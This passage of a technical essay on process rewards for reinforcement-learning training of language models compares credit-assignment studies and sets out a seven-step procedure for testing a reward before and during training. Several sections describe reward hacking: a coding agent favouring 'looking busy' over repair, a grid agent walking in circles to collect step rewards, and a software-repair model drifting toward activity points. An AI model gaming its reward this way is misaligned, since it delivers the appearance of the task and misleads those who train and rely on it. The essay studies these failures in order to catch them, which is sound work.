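However, the alignment was not a reliable sign of a failing run. In the runs where a weight of 5 on the step reward lowered accuracy, the alignment stayed between 0.97 and 1.00 throughout training, while accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. The policy's choices also became much more random, and it moved about 30 times as far from the initial model as it did with a low weight.

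A cosine measures only direction, so multiplying the step reward's update by 5 doesn't change the cosine. The reference can also share the reward's errors, because both came from continuations of at most 200 tokens. A good partial solution that needed 250 more tokens would count as a failure in both. Singh and colleagues suggest that the policy over-optimised the reward, but they did not isolate the cause.

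The *efficiency* test also accounts for noise. If $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change, a step of size $\eta$ along $u$ improves accuracy by at least about

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}[u\cdot h]-\frac{L}{2}\,\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}\|u\|^2.$$

The best $\eta$ gives $(\mathbb{E}[u\cdot h])^2/(2L\,\mathbb{E}\|u\|^2)$, which the test uses without the constant $2L$. An update therefore scores well if it points toward higher accuracy on average without being large and erratic.

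The $k=4$ reward was 1.56 times as efficient as GRPO per update but only 0.15 times as efficient per generated token, compared with 0.27 for $k=2$ and 0.45 for $k=1$. Training at equal tokens produced the same order. This order was easy to predict, though, because the three rewards were almost equally efficient per update, so the number of tokens each used per update would have been enough to rank them.

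Predicting the size of the effect is harder. Singh and colleagues assumed that a reward with efficiency $e$ per token would achieve as much with $t$ tokens as GRPO does with $et$. For $k=1$, the predicted accuracy was 35.9% and the actual accuracy was 34.3%. The two critics were predicted to beat GRPO by averages of 2.0 and 0.9 points, but the actual differences were 0.2 and 0.0. Across all five rewards, the predictions were too high by 0.8 to 1.8 points on average. An error of that size matters little for a reward that trails by 15 points, but it can make a reward that is no better than GRPO look worth adopting. The formula describes one plain gradient step of ideal size from the initial policy, whereas training takes many Adam steps at a fixed learning rate while the policy changes.

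### How far the two studies conflict

Both studies find that sampled credit helps when they ignore the cost of continuations. They disagree about whether it saves time, but their baselines and recipes differ:

| | VinePPO | Singh and colleagues' VinePPO-style variant |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline for training time | PPO with a learned critic | Outcome-only GRPO |
| Starting model | 1.1B and 7B, fine-tuned on the task | 1.5B, general instruction tuning |
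| Sampling points | Every reasoning step | Five fixed token positions |
| Continuations per point | 9 | 4 |
| Attempts per batch | 512 | 64 |
| Longest attempt | 1,024 tokens | 768 tokens |

Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of baseline. Kazemnejad and colleagues tuned PPO extensively and gave VinePPO the same settings, so their PPO baseline was not weak. But a method can be faster than well-tuned PPO and still slower than GRPO, which doesn't train a critic.

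The comparison also depends on the token limit and the model's prior training. With a limit of 380 tokens, 73% of the instruction-tuned model's first attempts were cut off. Much of its early training therefore went into learning to finish in time, which the outcome reward can teach through many updates that each take little compute. At 768 tokens, only 20% were cut off, and the $k=4$ reward's deficit at equal tokens shrank to 6.6 points. A model already fine-tuned on the task probably has less of this to learn, so each update can do more to improve its reasoning.

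Differences between the recipes may also explain why extra continuations saved time in one study and wasted it in the other. VinePPO uses the sampled values as the whole advantage, so their noise directly enters the update. Singh and colleagues varied $k$ in a reward that they added to GRPO's outcome advantage, which is already noisy. At $k=4$, the randomness of the continuations contributed only 4% of the update's mean squared size, so more continuations could do little to reduce its noise. Fixed token positions can also split a reasoning step, which makes the credit less precise.

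Tuning GRPO can matter as much as changing how credit is assigned. Doubling GRPO's learning rate raised its accuracy by 1.9 points on Qwen3-0.6B but lowered it by 3.2 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B. A gap of about one point between GRPO and the best step rewards could therefore disappear or reverse with different settings. VinePPO's original recipe still needs to be compared with well-tuned GRPO at equal training time.

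### Larger models, longer tasks and cheaper signals

Neither study trained a model with more than 7 billion parameters, and their attempts were short. Longer attempts make outcome credit noisier, so finer credit can help more, but sampling it also takes more compute. With nine continuations after every step except the last, scoring a 50-step attempt requires generating about as much text as 220 further attempts. A trainer could sample at only a few points, but it is an open question how many would be enough on long tasks.

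Token counts also leave out the time an agent spends running tests or waiting for a website. Each continuation repeats some of that work, even where the trainer can restore the environment. Signals taken from attempts the agent has already made avoid this repetition. TASPO, for instance, outperformed GRPO with the same interaction budget, although its guidance requires extra model calls.

The objection that finer credit takes too much compute is weakest when the checks need almost none. Lean already has to check a proof to determine the outcome, so finding the first invalid tactic adds little work. The main concern with such a signal is whether it measures progress.

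Better critics could also supply step-level credit without extra attempts. *TPPO* (2026) computes the value of a partial solution by adding up the critic's outputs over the text so far and treating the total as the log-odds of success. The method needs no step labels or continuations. To beat GRPO at equal time, such a critic would have to rank the possible next steps well enough to make up for the time spent training it.

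## How to test a proposed intermediate reward

Most designers start testing a process reward with a full training run, which takes more time and compute than any other way to find a flaw. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 92% of the 24 experts surveyed said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) offers eight sanity checks, most of which need no training. The procedure below builds on these checks and puts the least demanding tests first.

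### 1. Write down the objective and where the reward enters

The designer first writes two formulas, one for the outcome objective and one for what the trainer will optimise. Booth and colleagues also advise defining the reward twice, once to specify the task and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. The designer should also note the discount, what ends an attempt, how the trainer sums and normalises rewards, and whether the new term enters the reward, the advantage, a weight or a baseline. Where the new term enters matters because a flat bonus can change the best policy if it is added to the reward, but has no average effect if it is added to the advantage.

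Knox and colleagues reviewed reward functions from 19 papers on self-driving cars. Thirteen rewarded how the car drove, such as staying near the centre of the lane, as well as the results. Of the ten papers the team studied in detail, eight used such rewards, and none of the eight separated them from the true objective. When a car trained this way drives badly, it is hard to tell whether the reward or the learning algorithm caused the problem.

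Two of the sanity checks are for outcomes that the reward omits or counts twice. A reward for passing tests, for example, ignores damage to features that the tests don't cover. Points for running commands and for producing output largely reward the same activity twice. Writing all this down doesn't show whether the reward is good, but the other tests depend on it.

### 2. Check whether it is a potential difference

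Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy only if the code applies the right discount and deducts the remaining potential at the end of each attempt. The designer can check this on recorded attempts. With $\gamma=1$ and a final potential of zero, the process rewards of every attempt at the same prompt must add up to the same number, the negative of the starting potential. With a lower $\gamma$, the discounted sums must equal that number. The sample should include attempts that ran out of turns, because a trainer may skip that deduction for them.

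If the totals differ, the guarantee doesn't apply. The reward may still be safe in this task, but that depends on its size and accuracy. Equal totals are reassuring, but the check covers only the recorded attempts, and normalisation can still break the guarantee.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance between reward functions that ignores potential-based shaping. Their method, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first converts each reward function $R$ into a standard form:

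$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are two states and an action drawn at random. Shaping $R$ with a potential $\Phi$ adds $\gamma\Phi(s')$ to the reward for entering $s'$ and subtracts $\Phi(s')$ from the reward for leaving it. The first term in the brackets is the discounted average reward for leaving $s'$, so it includes $-\gamma\Phi(s')$, which cancels the extra reward for entering. The second term subtracts the average reward for leaving $s$, which cancels the $-\Phi(s)$ that shaping added. The third cancels the average potentials left over from the first two.

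EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a sample of steps. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so the distance doesn't depend on scale either.

On a small grid, Gleave and colleagues found a distance of 0 between a reward for reaching the goal and a shaped version of it that looked quite different. Two other rewards were 0.27 apart, although both favoured the same route when every move worked as intended. One had a large penalty beside that route, so the best routes differed once the agent could slip. Training on the grid without slipping would not have revealed this difference.

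Gleave and colleagues measured how far four learned rewards were from the true reward in a maze, and the choice of sampled steps made little difference. Each distance varied by less than a factor of two, and the ranking stayed the same. But a flaw can still go unnoticed if the sample rarely reaches it. To show this, they built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one remote state, where it is higher than at the goal. On steps from a random policy, Mirage was only 0.017 from the true reward, closer than a learned reward that produced an almost perfect policy (0.036). On a mixture of random and expert steps, Mirage's distance rose to 0.397. A policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward.

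EPIC also requires computing rewards for transitions between random states. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that learned rewards are inaccurate on these transitions because they are so unlike the training data. For a language model, the random next state would be a transcript that doesn't continue the current one, and a PRM's score for such a transition means little.

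The method can also miss the flat bonus. Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy in tasks that end, although *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) counts it among the changes that preserve the best policy. Adding 0.2 to every reward leaves $C(R)$ unchanged, so EPIC gives a distance of 0 between the coding agent's original reward and the version that made looking busy the better route. The comparison can detect the bonus only if it includes a final state where the agent stays forever and receives zero reward.

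A small distance also gives only a weak guarantee. Gleave and colleagues prove that optimising the wrong reward loses at most $16K\lVert R\rVert_2/(1-\gamma)$ times the distance, where $K$ is at least 1 and is larger when the sample covers the best policies' steps poorly. With $\gamma=0.99$, the multiplier is at least 1,600 times the size of the reward function.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) takes the environment into account and proves a tighter relation between distance and loss. One version of the method uses the advantage under a fixed policy as the standard form of a reward. For a coding agent that chooses between repair and looking busy with equal probability, a flat bonus of 0.2 per step changes the advantage of repair from +0.2 to −0.1 and that of looking busy from −0.2 to +0.1, which shows that the bonus reverses their ranking. But estimating a value function for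 a language model takes many attempts, so this comparison gives up much of the computation that EPIC saves.

### 3. Search for loops, delays and cheap repetitions

Next, the designer adds something useless to a finished attempt, such as a repeated command, a pause, or a change that the agent immediately undoes. If the total reward rises while the outcome stays the same, the reward has a loophole. For a policy that already behaves badly, Knox and colleagues suggest editing out the bad behaviour with as few changes as possible and checking whether the total falls. The designer should also check the credit for individual steps, since Gao and colleagues' Delta reward could favour filler even though its total was fixed.

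Designers overlook loopholes when they judge each situation separately. Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to design rewards for a simple grid game. The agent has to eat as often as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners. Most experts (83%) set the rewards by ranking how good each combination of hunger and thirst seemed. One gave 0.3 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty, which made standing at the water and drinking forever the best policy. 53% of the experts submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least one layout.

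Language models make the same mistake. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote reward code for small grid puzzles. In one puzzle, the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. One generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward step, so fifty steps added up to a full point wherever the agent went. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time.

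This search finds only loopholes that someone thinks to try. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes manual checking as impractical for a domain as complex as driving. Focusing on cases that look difficult can also miss flaws. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a program proposed test situations for a driving reward, and a crash occurred on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles.

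### 4. Compute when a worse policy overtakes a better one

A loophole matters more if the bonus is large enough to make exploiting it worthwhile. For a good policy and a worse one that collects more process reward, the worse one overtakes when the coefficient exceeds

$$c^*=\frac{J_{\text{good}}-J_{\text{worse}}}{K_{\text{worse}}-K_{\text{good}}}.$$

For the coding agent's flat bonus, this is $0.4/3$, the threshold of 0.133 found earlier. The threshold can be much lower on hard tasks. If a careful policy fixes a bug 5% of the time with 4 commands and a careless one fixes it 2% of the time with 10, a bonus above $0.03/6=0.005$ per command favours the careless policy. Measuring such a small difference in success may take several hundred attempts per policy, and an undiscovered loophole could lower the threshold further.

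Knox and colleagues ran a similar comparison on nine driving rewards, using a car that crashes halfway to its destination and one that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crashing car a higher score.

They then calculated how often a car could crash before a reward preferred leaving it parked. If $G$ is the total reward of a trip, the two options are equally good when the probability of success $p$ satisfies

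$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even the strictest allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as estimated for such a driver.

The same calculation shows how a process reward changes the risk an agent should accept. Suppose a correct patch earns 1, a harmful patch −1 and no patch 0. The agent should then submit a patch only if it is more than 50% likely to be correct. If working on a patch also earns 0.5 in process rewards, a correct patch earns 1.5 in total and a harmful one −0.5, so the agent should submit any patch that is more than 25% likely to be correct.

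These calculations assume that the trainer maximises the sum of the rewards. They don't apply to a term added to the advantage, and normalisation can make the coefficient irrelevant.

### 5. Compute the advantages in three kinds of group

The designer can see the effect of normalisation by running the trainer's own advantage code on a few groups. Suppose a reward pays 0.02 per command and four attempts use 3, 5, 8 and 10 commands. Ordinary GRPO gives these advantages:

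| Commands | All four fail | Only the first passes | All four pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.30 | +1.72 | −1.30 |
| 5 | −0.56 | −0.71 | −0.56 |
| 8 | +0.56 | −0.56 | +0.56 |
| 10 | +1.30 | −0.46 | +1.30 |

The mixed group strongly favours the attempt that passed, while the other two favour whichever attempt ran the most commands. The overall effect depends on how common each kind of group is. If 5% of attempts pass, all four fail in 81% of groups. The designer should repeat the calculation for the success rates expected later in training, when groups where all four pass become common.

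This test takes minutes and can reveal a cancelled coefficient before training starts. But it covers only a single update, so it can't show how the policy will respond over hundreds.

### 6. Compare successes and failures at the same task

For the process reward to help, it should usually be higher for successful attempts than for failed attempts at the same task. A simple measure is how often a success outscores a failure at the same task, where 50% is no better than chance. Pooling different tasks can be misleading, because a PRM that gives high scores to every patch for easy bugs and low scores to every patch for hard ones will have scores that correlate with success, even if it scores good and bad patches for the same bug alike.

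Comparing attempts at the same task also avoids an error caused by shaping, which changes each attempt's total reward by the potential of its starting state. Gleave and colleagues tried measuring the distance between rewards by correlating the total rewards of whole attempts. Two equivalent rewards came out 0.56 apart because the attempts began in different states. Attempts at the same prompt share a starting state, so shaping changes all their totals by the same amount.

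A correlation can disappear once the policy starts optimising the score, so the designer should also read the highest-scoring failures, which show what the policy could learn to imitate. If the policy never solves a task, there are no successes to compare, but people can still judge which failures came closer. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric for how well a reward agrees with human preferences between sets of attempts, and warns that the metric is unreliable if people's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

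Automatic alarms are less dependable. In their study of rewards written by language models, Wang and colleagues raised an alarm when the average shaped reward exceeded 0.5 but success was below 20%, to catch agents like the one that walked in circles. When they removed the alarm, success on another puzzle rose from 71% to 100%. Each figure comes from three runs, and results on that puzzle vary widely, but they suspect that false alarms led the language model to rewrite rewards that were working.

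### 7. Train against an outcome-only baseline, then withdraw the reward

Designers still need to compare a reward that passes these tests with an outcome-only baseline in training. The comparison is fair only if they tune the baseline just as carefully, because a reward that suits one learner may fail with another. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for the eating game and ranked the functions by how well the agents did at the actual task. Changing the discount or the learning rate almost completely changed the ranking, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. On a smaller set of functions, correlations across four learning algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. These results come from one small game, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere.

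The baseline also needs the same total compute, including the compute used to design the proposed reward. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Wang and colleagues' refined reward scored 472, compared with 453 for the standard reward. But refining it had used up to 600 extra episodes. With those extra episodes, the standard reward scored 882.

Their grid puzzles show how much the choice of baseline affects the conclusion. The table gives success rates in percent:

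| Reward | Key and door puzzle | Corridor puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 2.3 | 11.7 |
| Written once by the language model | 58.3 | 31.2 |
| Rewritten after seeing the results | 68.6 | 11.5 |
| Same, plus a list of common mistakes | 87.6 | 70.7 |
| Same, plus an automatic diagnosis | 97.6 | 86.7 |

The best process rewards clearly beat the outcome reward on these two puzzles. The value of diagnosing each failure is less certain, because the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues also tested three language models with the same instructions for the first draft as for the revisions. After correcting for multiple tests, they found no clear benefit from revising in any of the six comparisons. On LavaGap, a simpler puzzle about avoiding lava, the outcome reward reached 64.4%, while the reward written once reached only 38.2%.

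The designer should judge the runs by outcome alone, on tasks outside the training set. A poor result could still come from either a faulty reward or a failure of optimisation, and Skalse and colleagues note that evaluating a reward by training a policy confuses the two. A good result can also mislead. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an agent that should prefer A to B and B to C, but whose reward ranks A first, then C, then B. The agent behaves correctly while A is available, but chooses C over B when it isn't.

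Finally, the designer removes the process reward and continues training on the outcome alone. Knox and colleagues recommend such temporary shaping because the final stage then optimises the true objective. If success rises after the removal, the process reward was probably limiting the policy. The designer should first save a copy of the policy, and should remove the reward while the policy still succeeds regularly, because a slow withdrawal came too late in Wang's dark-room experiment.

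### A software-repair reward put through the tests

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes six runs training a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 real software bugs from SWE-bench, using shell commands in a sandbox. The first run rewarded only passing the tests, and within about 30 training steps the model's outputs had shrunk to around four tokens. From the fourth run on, Verma added points for activity, including attempt length, commands run, output and edits. The sixth run stayed stable for 146 steps, but only about 5% of its attempts passed any test. Verma concludes that the points created "a gradient" toward activity instead of repair.

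The pencil-and-paper tests would have raised doubts before training. The objective was a passing test suite, but the added points measured effort. They also overlapped, since an extra command adds length and output too. Their total varied with the amount of activity, so they weren't a complete potential-based reward. Running a harmless command twice would earn more than running it once, although the sixth run's ten-turn limit restricted such padding.

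The activity points were also large compared with what success could earn. Only 5% of attempts passed a test, so even if each of those had earned a full point, they would account for only 0.05 of the final average reward of about 0.181. Most of the reward therefore came from activity. At that pass rate, at least two-thirds of groups of eight would contain no success, and the activity points would determine every advantage in those groups. Wang and colleagues' alarm would not have gone off, because the average reward was below 0.5.

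There were too few successes to compare reliably with failures, so the most useful check at that stage would have been to read the highest-scoring failures. An agent might have scored well for activity by finding the right file or by listing the same directory ten times.

The training runs are harder to interpret. The fourth run changed both the reward and the way the trainer averaged the loss, and the sixth changed several settings at once, although Verma presents the series as changing one thing at a time. None of the runs used the final settings without the activity points. The average reward fell slightly, from 0.196 at step 16 to 0.181 at step 146, so the policy didn't get better at collecting the points, which weakens the claim that it learned to look busy. Verma's other explanation, that the bugs were too hard for this model to solve often enough to learn from, fits the run at least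 as well. The tests could have exposed the flawed reward, but fixing it might not have been enough to make the model learn.
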